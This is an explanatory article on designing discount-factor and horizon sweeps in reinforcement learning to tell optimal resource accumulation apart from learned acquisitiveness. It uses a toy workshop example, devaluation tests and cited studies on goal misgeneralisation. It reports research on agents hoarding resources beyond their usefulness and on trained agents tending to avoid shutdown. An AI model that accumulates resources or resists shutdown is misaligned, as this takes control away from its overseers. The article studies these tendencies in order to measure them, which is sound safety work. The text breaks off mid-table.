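# Designing discount and horizon sweeps that isolate learned acquisitiveness

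## Background: discounting, resources and the question a horizon sweep asks

A horizon sweep is an experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The experimenter trains the same agent several times in the same environment, changing only how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Here the question is whether the agent accumulates more of a storable resource, such as money, fuel or computing time, when the distant future counts for more. This question comes from AI safety research, where researchers have long worried that capable agents will gather resources almost regardless of their task, and that far-sighted agents will gather the most.

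### Markov decision processes and discounting

The usual mathematical setting for such experiments is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. In an experiment on accumulation, that includes the agent's resource stock, which is the amount of the resource it holds.

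In a toy example, an agent runs a workshop, and the state is the number of machines it owns. On each step it decides how many more to buy, and each purchase subtracts 2 units of reward. From the next step on, the first machine brings in 1 unit of reward per step, the second a half, the third a third, and so on, because the best jobs go to the first machine. Machines never wear out, and the agent can't sell them.

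A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Buy four machines at once, then stop" describes a policy in the workshop. The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards scaled down:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], starting from state s

Here r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ is the reward on the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Every finite MDP of this kind has at least one optimal policy, but which policies are optimal can depend on γ.

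At γ = 0.5, a single reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now has a present value of 100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1, so an agent would do better to take a reward of 1 immediately. The same reward is worth about 35 at γ = 0.9 and about 90 at γ = 0.99.

Because γ values are hard to compare by eye, researchers often convert them into an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. As Chen and colleagues explain, this quantity is proportional to the number of steps it takes for a reward to lose half its worth. It is a rough scale rather than a cut-off, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its worth.

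Economists use the same number but usually mean something else by it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the discount factor in economics describes a preference, namely how willing someone is to trade present consumption for future consumption. In reinforcement learning it is often just a setting the programmer picks, partly because a γ below 1 keeps an endless stream of rewards from adding up to infinity and makes the standard solution methods converge on one answer. A horizon sweep combines the two uses somewhat awkwardly, because the experimenter varies γ as a setting but wants to interpret the results as the behavior of a more or less patient agent.

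### Planning and learning

There are two different ways to get a policy for an MDP. If the transition rule and reward function are fully known, a program called a planner can compute an optimal policy without acting in the environment. One classical method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the long-run worth of every action in every state. It then replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated worth of the best action in the next state (averaged if several states could follow), and repeats this pass many times. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. Reducing the error to one per cent of its initial size therefore takes at most 7 passes at γ = 0.5, 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Even 459 passes take little compute in a small environment.

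A learning agent has no such description to work from. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts its policy accordingly. When it gathers its own data, it also has to divide its time between trying unfamiliar actions and using the ones that have worked so far. Some learning algorithms estimate a model from their data and use it to plan, but that model comes from limited experience and may be wrong.

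An exact planner's policy depends only on the environment, the reward function and γ, except that when several policies tie for best, it may return any of them. A learned policy also depends on which situations the agent met in training, how long it trained and what its learning algorithm picked up easily. So a trained agent, unlike an exact planner, can have habits that its reward function doesn't favor. Learned acquisitiveness, a trained tendency to acquire or keep resources beyond what the training objective rewards, would be one such habit.

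### Why accumulation might rise with the horizon

A resource typically takes effort to acquire now and brings benefits later, so whether it is worth having depends on how heavily those benefits are discounted. In the workshop, the first machine brings in 1 unit per step from the next step onward, so its discounted income is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). The second machine is worth half as much as the first, and the third is worth a third as much. Buying the next machine is worthwhile as long as its discounted income exceeds its price of 2.

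| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Discounted income of the first machine | Machines worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49 |

The reward function is the same in every row, but the optimal number of machines in the workshop ranges from zero at one end of the table to 49 at the other.

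In other environments, lengthening the horizon can make a choice better and then worse again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two small forks where the agent chooses once between a left and a right branch. In the first, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. The right branch becomes the better choice once γ passes roughly 0.47, as one would expect. In the second, the left branch still gives 10 immediately, but the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Here the right branch is best only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a very short horizon gives little weight to the 50, and for an agent with a long horizon the later loss nearly cancels it. A resource that needs upkeep or brings some other delayed penalty could easily follow the same pattern, with the best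 amount to hold first rising and then falling as the horizon grows.

This expectation is based on the instrumental convergence thesis. As Nick Bostrom put it in 2012, certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Standard examples include acquiring resources and staying in operation. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that most of the proposed examples, including acquiring resources, can be treated as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

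Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney finds some truth in it but shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we already know something about its final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. Bostrom's version of the thesis also leaves out the discount factor, which matters because an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to give up immediate reward for something that is useful only later.

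### What the theory leaves open

The best-known formal treatment is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorems are about options and reachable states. Resources come up mainly in the closing discussion, where they extrapolate from their results and conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still lists several questions about the discount rate as open, including a conjecture that instrumental convergence, where it exists at all, exists at almost all discount rates.

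Even a proof of the accumulation conjecture would cover only optimal policies, which nobody deploys in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. They leave the extension to learned policies for future work, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later paper, from 2023, in which Krakovna and Kramar argue formally that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. This supplies the missing result about learned goals, but it concerns only shutdown and rests on assumptions about which goals training produces. It does not predict how large a stock a trained agent will hold, or how the stock changes with γ. *The Veto Variable* also reports Turner's own argument that reward is not what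 trained policies optimise. If he is right, a theorem about reward-maximising policies may be a poor guide to what training produces, and the trained agent could accumulate either less or more than the optimum.

This is the gap that a horizon sweep is meant to fill. It replaces the missing derivation with a measurement.

### The simplest sweep

The simplest version of the experiment needs one environment with a storable resource, one reward function, one learning algorithm and several discount factors, such as the five in the table above. The experimenter trains a new agent at each value of γ, then runs each trained agent from the same starting state and records its resource stock after a fixed number of steps. Plotting that stock against the effective horizon gives a curve with five points. In the workshop, agents that had learned perfectly would end with 0, 1, 4, 9 and 49 machines.

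Leibo and colleagues (2017) ran similar experiments in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, training pairs of agents in a game where each apple collected gave a reward of 1. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Firing the beam earned no reward. Agents trained with a higher discount factor used it more readily, and Leibo and colleagues suggest this is probably because removing a rival brings reward only later, through undisturbed access to the apples. When apples grew back very quickly, even the far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. These results are some evidence that trained agents with longer horizons will give up immediate reward for control over a resource. But the experiments measured aggression, and agents received the reward as soon as they picked up an apple, so there was no stock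 to accumulate.

Samiei and colleagues ran a fuller sweep with ten discount factors. Nine had effective horizons that roughly doubled from 2 steps up to 512, and the tenth was the undiscounted case, γ = 1. Their agents foraged for 40 rewards scattered over a grid. Performance peaked at an effective horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards were tightly clustered and about 32 when they were more spread out. The agents again had nothing to store, and the plots show return and reward per step. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training with a longer horizon yields more of whatever the agent collects.

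Suppose someone runs the five-point sweep in the workshop and the trained agents finish with 0, 2, 6, 15 and 70 machines. This increase could have several causes. Under the best policy, the number of machines also grows with γ. Training may have worked better at some settings than at others, some of the purchases may have been exploration, and the agents may have learned a disposition to acquire. We can't distinguish these causes from the curve alone, so it isn't enough to conclude that longer horizons make agents acquisitive.

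## What counts as learned acquisitiveness, and what a rising curve can show

Across the five workshop agents, holdings rose from 0 to 70 machines. Under optimal policies, they would have risen from 0 to 49, because at γ = 0.99 each of the first 49 machines earns more than its price. Most of the rise is therefore what successful training should produce.

The remaining 21 machines are excess stock, which is the trained agent's stock minus the optimal stock at the same discount factor. None of them earns back its price in discounted income. But a mistake can produce excess stock as easily as a habit can. Learned acquisitiveness is a tendency that has to persist in other circumstances, including when the resources are no longer profitable, so seventy machines in one workshop can't establish it.

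### Optimal and excess stock

At every discount factor,

observed stock at γ = optimal stock at γ + excess stock at γ

For the five workshop agents, the split comes out as follows.

| Discount factor | Observed stock | Optimal stock | Excess stock | Excess as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
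| 0.99 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 43% |

The excess grows with every increase in γ when measured in machines, but as a share of the optimal stock it moves up and down and is smallest at the longest horizon. Whether a longer horizon made these agents more excessive therefore depends on the unit, which an experimenter should choose before seeing the results.

The equation is true by definition, whatever caused the excess. The excess can be negative, for instance when an agent trains badly and buys too little. If several policies are optimal, the optimal stock may be a range instead of a single number, and only stock outside that range counts as excess.

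An agent can score well while holding a large excess of machines. If the agent at γ = 0.99 buys all its machines at the start, the 21 surplus machines cost 42 units of reward and bring in about 35 in discounted income. The net loss of about 7 units is about 2 per cent of the best attainable value, roughly 345, even though the agent holds 43 per cent too many machines.

### From a rising curve to a disposition

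To get from "stock rises with the horizon" to "a longer horizon made the agent acquisitive", an experimenter needs five premises:

1. The sweep really changed how far ahead the trained policies look, and changed nothing else that affects gathering.
2. The experimenter knows how the optimal stock changed.
3. Training came equally close to the optimum at every setting.
4. Exploration does not explain the extra stock.
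5. The gathering outlasts its usefulness, and does so more at longer horizons.

If the sweep changed something besides the horizon, the experimenter will credit the horizon with an effect that has another cause. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily this could happen. In its Monster Gridworld, an apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster −1. The agent can also pick up shields and store up to ten. A shield brings no reward, but when a monster runs into an agent that holds one, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, shields were useless. Agents trained on 100 or 200 steps then picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random, but those trained on 25 steps kept collecting them and got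 fewer apples as a result.

Shah and colleagues attribute the lower hoarding in longer episodes to what the agents met in training. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the short-episode agents had little experience of a board on which shields were useless. Episode length changed this experience as well as how far ahead reward counted, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon on hoarding.

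An experimenter who doesn't know the optimal stock may mistake correct learning for acquisitiveness, for example by attributing all 70 machines to the agent's character. The experimenter may also overlook excess stock. Suppose that upkeep costs make the optimal stock fall from 10 to 4 as the horizon lengthens, while the trained agents hold 10 throughout. The observed curve is flat, even though the agents' excess over the optimum rises from 0 to 6.

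If the long-horizon agents are less fully trained than the short-horizon ones, their surplus may consist of errors that more training would remove, and the experimenter will mistake a worse fit for a disposition. Matching the agents on normalised regret, their scaled shortfall from the best value, removes much of this problem. Exploration can also look like hoarding, because the workshop has no way to sell machines. A policy that buys a machine at random on 2 per cent of its steps adds about 20 machines in 1,000 steps and never loses one.

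An agent that buys 70 machines when 49 would be best, but buys none when machines stop earning, has misjudged an amount. If we called it acquisitive, we would wrongly expect it to keep gathering elsewhere. If agents at every discount factor keep buying to the same degree after machines stop earning, they may well be acquisitive, but the horizon didn't cause it.

### Hard cases

An agent that gathers food all summer for a winter that always comes may hold an enormous stock by autumn. If an optimal policy would hold the same amount on the same date, the agent has no excess and is not acquisitive. It could count as acquisitive if it stored just as much in a year when its observations showed that no winter was coming.

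An agent that never learned how to spend is a less clear case, because it may gather at the right rate and still build up a stock. Recording acquisition and spending separately will show this, and so will starting the agent with a full store to see whether it gathers more. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related oddity. Their agents moved through mazes of keys and chests, where the only reward came from opening chests and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents routinely went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Occasionally they also left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory display of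 keys they already held. The detours for real keys are a candidate for learned acquisitiveness, but the pursuit of the display looks at least partly like a failure of perception.

An agent may also pick up unfamiliar items to find out what they do. If it stops gathering them once it has seen what they do, it was probably exploring. An ordinary planner starts with a full description of the environment and doesn't need to explore, so comparing the agent with it would count exploration as excess. A fairer comparison is with the best policy that has the same information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes a similar allowance for agents that can't observe which version of an environment they are in. Such agents have some "irreducible regret", a shortfall that no policy can avoid.

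Learned acquisitiveness is harder to identify when picking up an item carries no penalty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents in a grid world that picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of their runs. The paper conjectures that training had taught the language models to associate keys with progress in games. If taking the key carries no penalty, policies that take it and policies that leave it tie for best, so taking it doesn't count as excess acquisition. A small penalty for each item picked up would break the tie. An agent that then leaves the key was indifferent to it, while one that still takes it has a tendency the objective doesn't support.

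Whether an agent that still saves with five steps left is hoarding depends on what it already has. In the workshop at γ = 0.99, a first machine bought with five steps left, counting the present one, still earns about 3.9 units in discounted income against its price of 2. A second would earn 1.95, slightly less than its price. So an agent with no machines should buy one, and an agent with ten should buy nothing.

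### Making the resource worthless

Researchers who study animal learning have long had a similar problem. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food or because pressing has become automatic, and the two look the same from outside. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze research, traces the solution to Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. In their method, called outcome devaluation, experimenters make the food worthless to the animal, most often by pairing it with an injection that causes illness, and then watch whether the animal keeps responding. Researchers call the behavior goal-directed if the animal stops and habitual if it continues.

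*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes' access to either the flavor of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever or another flavor. The experimenters then counted lever presses without giving any food. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for. Withholding food matters because an animal fed during the test could learn the food's new value then, and the result would no longer reflect what it had learned before.

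A trained network allows a stricter version, because the experimenter can freeze the policy so that nothing in the test changes its weights. (A policy with memory can still adapt within an episode, so the first steps after the change are the most informative.) The experimenter runs the frozen policy from the same starting states under two conditions, one in which the resource pays and one in which it doesn't, and counts what it gathers in each. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, a study of rats, uses an index that carries over directly:

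devaluation index = (G_valued − G_worthless) / (G_valued + G_worthless)

Here G is the number of items gathered, whereas the rat study counts lever presses. An agent that gathers 20 items when they pay and none when they don't scores 1, and an agent that gathers equally in both conditions scores 0. It helps to run a random policy as a baseline, since an agent crossing a grid will pick up some items by accident. Suppose the trained agent gathers 20 items when they pay and 4 when they don't, and a random agent also gathers 4 worthless items. The trained agent's index is only 0.67, although it has stopped looking for worthless items.

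In the workshop, each machine still costs 2 units after machines stop earning, so the optimal number of new machines is zero at every discount factor. A reward-seeking policy would stop buying as soon as it observed the change, while a policy with a disposition to acquire would keep buying. If the curve still rises with γ, the optimal policy can't explain the rise, which makes devaluation particularly useful in a horizon sweep.

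Monster Gridworld contains an accidental devaluation, because destroying the last monster makes shields worthless. Keys and Chests comes close to one, since keys beyond the number of chests are useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt it with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They computed the best attainable return for each maze and recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. With standard training, agents over-collected keys when fewer than roughly 10 per cent of the training mazes were rich in keys. Most of these agents still did well on ordinary mazes, so general incompetence doesn't explain the result. The measure is cruder than excess stock, though, because they treat carrying more than three keys as a sign of over-collection, and the best policy may often carry fewer.

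*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people, so the persistent behavior this test looks for can be hard to produce even in subjects who can follow instructions. An agent that stops gathering also need not be planning ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that some learners store predictions of which states follow which and combine them with current rewards, so they respond to a changed reward much as a planner would. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that deliberate and habitual control can jointly produce the same action. A devaluation index therefore measures how far gathering depends on the payoff but does not identify the mechanism behind it.

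### Announcing a short remaining time

The other test keeps the reward a resource yields the same but shortens the time left to collect it. The experimenter signals in the policy's observations that the episode will end in a few steps. A reward-seeking policy stops acquiring once a new resource can no longer yield more reward than is given up to acquire it and, where the environment allows it, spends what it has stored. A disposition-driven policy keeps acquiring, or reaches the end with its store unspent.

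With five steps left and no machines in the workshop, the optimal purchase is zero at γ = 0.5 and one machine at each of the other four discount factors. The optimal curve, which ran from 0 to 49 in the original sweep, is now almost flat. If agents trained at γ = 0.99 still buy dozens of machines and agents trained at γ = 0.75 buy one, the extra purchases are in excess of the optimum.

The two tests can give conflicting results. An agent that stops buying when machines become worthless may still ignore a short deadline, perhaps because it never learned to use the clock. It therefore helps to check separately whether the agent reacts to remaining time in a choice that doesn't involve resources.

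### States the policy never trained on

Both tests require the policy to detect that something has changed. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the researchers disconnected a shock device from one of each participant's wrists and told them it would deliver no more shocks. A policy whose only input is the number of machines gets no such information, so it will behave identically whether or not the machines earn. The state needs to include a signal of the change, but if that signal never varied in training, the network had no chance to learn what it means, and the frozen policy may behave as before.

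Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation stops acting sensibly, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it remains competent but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and lost reward. Aimless wandering after devaluation is therefore no evidence of acquisitiveness, whereas efficient gathering of worthless items is some evidence, although the agent may only be overlooking an unfamiliar signal.

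A high training score is only limited evidence that a policy has learned the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that fully pursues a substitute goal can still be approximately optimal in training if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and such situations make up 1 per cent of training, a policy that always favors the substitute can come within 0.02 of the best average return. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

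Including some training episodes with a worthless resource would make the signal familiar, but enough of them would also train away the habit of gathering it. In CoinRun, a platform game studied by Langosco and colleagues, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using two resources, such as timber and ore, and having the signal sometimes mark timber as worthless during training, but never ore. If the agent learns to leave marked timber alone but later gathers ore with the same mark, unfamiliarity with the signal becomes a weaker explanation. It remains possible, because the agent may not apply what it learned about timber to ore.

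### Reward and what a trained policy pursues

"Reward-seeking" in these tests means only that a policy gathers when the training objective would reward gathering, not that the agent values reward for its own sake. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that most trained agents won't value reward in that way. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will probably come to pursue getting rubbish into bins, because its decisions were about that when the reward arrived.

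Turner argues that training selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. In the workshop, buying machines accompanies later income for the first 49 purchases. A policy shaped this way could stop at 49, or it could have learned something closer to "buy machines" and keep buying. Turner's argument makes excess stock easier to understand, but it doesn't predict how large the excess will be, or even that it will be positive.

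The argument also depends on the algorithm. Value iteration provably converges to an optimal policy, and so do some simple learners if they try every action often enough. Turner accepts these theorems but thinks their conditions can't realistically be met in the real world, where an agent can't try everything and survive. In a small workshop an agent can try nearly everything, so the argument is weakest there. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A sweep could test some of this disagreement by running a policy-gradient learner and a table-based one in the same environment.

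Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalize a related idea. They consider all the goals under which an agent's behavior in training would have been optimal, and assume that training picks one at random. In a new situation, at least n/(n+1) of these goals favor avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of reachable states that the agent can revisit often enough for their discounted visits to add up to more than one. This minimum share is a half with one such state and nine-tenths with nine. As γ rises, n grows or stays the same. This is a reason to expect some learned tendencies to strengthen with the horizon, but it rests on strong assumptions, including that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training.

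### Whether to subtract the optimum at all

A serious objection to this subtraction is that it removes the behaviour behind the classic worry about far-sighted agents, which is that accumulating resources really would serve their goals. The clearest example is an agent that makes no mistakes. If the workshop agents had learned perfectly, their excess stock would have stayed at zero while their holdings climbed from 0 to 49 machines. That zero would not be reassuring if the machines were a city's power supply. The worry also extends beyond perfect optimisers, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many other decision procedures tend to keep options open, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

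The objection is right about the danger. The remedy is to plot observed and optimal stock on the same axes, with the results of the persistence tests beside them, because the optimal stock and any excess over it call for different responses. When the optimal stock is itself alarmingly high, better training can't solve the problem, because it only moves the agent closer to that stock. Further training might bring the agent at γ = 0.99 down from 70 machines to 49, but getting it down to 10 would require a different reward, a limit on purchases or a shorter horizon.

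Excess stock responds to training, as the key-rich mazes showed. It deserves attention even when it reduces reward only slightly, because the reward lost in training is a poor guide to the harm elsewhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple environment in which an agent that values useful intermediate steps for their own sake produces highly undesirable outcomes, contrary to the hope that such an agent would still behave much as people would want.

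## Discount factor, episode length and the horizon a trained policy acts on

A horizon sweep is informative only if it changes how far ahead the trained policies look. Changing a setting in the training script doesn't guarantee this, because "horizon" can refer to several settings that interact, and many popular learning algorithms don't optimize their stated discounted objective.

The term "horizon" can refer to at least four settings. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards in the objective. A fixed episode length stops every run after the same number of steps. A constant termination probability gives every run the same chance of ending after each step. Planner depth is the number of steps a planner simulates from the current state before each action.

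In the workshop, each machine costs 2 units and the nth one brings in 1/n per step. A discount factor of 0.9, an undiscounted episode of ten steps, a 10 per cent chance of termination per step and a planner that simulates ten steps (counting the present one) each put the first machine's future income at 9 units, so four machines are worth buying at the start. An agent that still has no machines on the ninth step should buy four under the discount factor or the random ending, and the planner would also buy four. In the ten-step episode, however, the agent should buy none, because a machine would cost 2 units and earn only 1 before the end.

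The rough counterpart of planner depth in a learning agent is the number of future steps, H, that its value estimates cover. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained some agents with estimates of only the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, and varied H instead of γ.

### Discounting and random endings

Discounting by γ and surviving each step with probability γ are equivalent in theory. Suppose an episode continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the agent does, and every reward counts in full until the episode ends. The agent collects reward rₜ only if the episode has survived t times, which happens with probability γᵗ. On average, then, a policy collects

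E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

which is its discounted value in a task that never ends. Since this is true of every policy, the two schemes rank all policies identically and have the same optimal ones. The average episode also lasts 1/(1−γ) steps, the same number as the effective horizon.

The equivalence fails if the agent can influence when the episode ends. For example, if a larger stock of food makes an agent more likely to survive, the agent has a reason to gather that plain discounting doesn't give it. The equivalence also fails if ending the episode brings a reward or penalty, or if the objective depends on risk as well as average return. If a script uses both discounting and random termination, the discount factor is multiplied by the chance of surviving each step. A discount factor of 0.99 with a 1 per cent chance of termination therefore amounts to a discount factor of 0.9801.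 This cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50, and the optimal number of machines from 49 to 24.

The two schemes give a learner very different data. Under discounting, it can see late steps as often as early ones, but rewards there count for little. Under random endings, late rewards count in full, but the learner rarely gets that far. At γ = 0.99, about 5 per cent of episodes reach step 300 and fewer than 1 per cent reach step 500. Random endings also make returns noisier. Buying 49 machines costs 98 units and brings in about 4.5 units per step, so it takes 22 steps to recover the outlay. About a fifth of episodes end before that, and in those the optimal policy loses reward, so a learner has to average over many episodes to discover that buying is worthwhile.

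Random interruptions can also change what an agent learns by changing where it spends its time. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four algorithms on five simulated-robot tasks that never reset, then added a small chance per step (0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001) of returning the robot to a starting position. Overall, the agents learned significantly better policies with resets. In one task, an agent learning to make a humanoid robot stand up got stuck in a small set of poor positions, and resets got it out. Rewards after a reset still counted, so the resets were not true terminations and did not shorten the horizon as terminations do. The result therefore shows an effect of interruption itself. In a sweep over termination probabilities, the short-horizon agents also return to an empty store far more often and get little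 practice at holding a large one.

Varying γ in the objective and keeping the episodes the same is therefore usually simpler, but running both versions at one or two discount factors is a helpful check. If the optimal stock is the same and the trained agents' stocks differ, the difference comes from training.

Economists face a similar choice when they study long-run cooperation, since they can't set a person's discount factor directly. They can end a game at random after each round or shrink the payoffs from one round to the next. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compared four procedures, all with a discount factor of 0.75, in an experiment with 192 students. The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation paid each player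 40 points and mutual defection 20, while a lone defector got 48 and the partner 12. With these payoffs, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect later.

| Procedure | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|
| Random termination after every round | 75% |
| Four rounds of shrinking payoffs, then random termination | 53% |
| Random termination, announced only after each block of four rounds | 61% |
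| Four rounds of shrinking payoffs, then one final game standing in for the rest | 68% |

When Fréchette and Yuksel cut the payoff for mutual cooperation to 24, so that cooperation was unsustainable at that discount factor, first-round cooperation fell to 25 per cent or less under every procedure. The drop was 55 percentage points under ordinary random termination and 27 with shrinking payoffs followed by random termination. In the version with a final game, experienced players cooperated less and less over the first four rounds, much as people do when they know a game is about to end. Their choice in the final game also no longer depended on how the match had begun, so the threat of later punishment wasn't what sustained cooperation.

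This is a reason not to treat formally equivalent horizons as interchangeable, but it doesn't apply exactly to the workshop. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, so the theory allows different levels of cooperation under the different procedures, whereas the workshop has a single best number of machines at each discount factor in the original sweep.

### Known endings and hidden clocks

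When episodes have a fixed length, an agent's behavior near the end depends on whether it can observe the step number. Suppose the workshop's owner could sell machines back for 1 unit each. On the last step, a machine will earn no more income, so an optimal policy sells them all and finishes with none. An agent that observes only how many machines it has can't tell the last step from an earlier one, so it can't reliably keep 20 machines on step 99 and sell them on step 100. It will probably finish with all 20 and look like a hoarder. As with an agent that explores, the fair comparison is with the best policy that has the same information, because comparing this agent with a planner that observes the step number would make it appear to have 20 excess machines.

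Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even simpler case. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and jump. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't follow that plan, and in an episode of more than a few steps its best choice is never to jump. In a separate task, a simulated one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop forward and then throw itself ahead just before the limit, a move Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish".

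A programmer also has to decide what a time limit means. It may be a real deadline, after which nothing more can happen, or just a convenient place to stop collecting data. Many learning algorithms update their estimate of a state's value from the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state, a step known as bootstrapping. At the end of an episode, the update can take two forms:

- if the task has really ended: target = r
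- if the experimenter merely stopped the run: target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Whether the step limit is treated as a real ending or a cutoff can determine the horizon on its own. In the original workshop, with ten-step episodes and γ = 0.99, the first machine earns about 8.6 units of discounted income if the limit is a real ending, and an agent should buy four machines. If the limit only cuts the run short, the correct target includes all the income that would have followed, and an agent should buy 49.

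Pardo and colleagues showed the effect of these choices in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and an episode lasted only three steps. All the agents used the same learning method and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent that treated the limit as a real ending but had no clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the larger reward, as it should in a task without a deadline. Bootstrapping at the limit also let the hopping robot learn from episodes of a few hundred steps to keep going for at least a million.

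At the time, the standard versions of many benchmark tasks treated time limits as real endings and gave the agent no clock. Practice has since become more explicit. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, separates "termination", where the task has ended, from "truncation", where the experimenter has run out of time. Its example is a racing agent that should optimise for an exact number of laps in one case and drive as if the race would continue in the other. Having two signals doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm uses them correctly, however. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits substantially improved results on some simulated-robot tasks, and noted that researchers often leave this choice undocumented. A horizon sweep needs to report it, along with whether the agent could see the remaining time. (Turn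 limits for language-model agents raise the same issue.)

Episode length can also hide the effect of the discount factor. In a 50-step episode with a real ending, the last reward has a weight of γ⁴⁹, which is 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 at γ = 0.999, so raising γ further can change little. The workshop shows how this affects the optimal stock.

| Discount factor | Weight of the 50th reward | Machines worth buying in a 50-step episode | Machines worth buying in an endless task |
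|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 4 | 4 |
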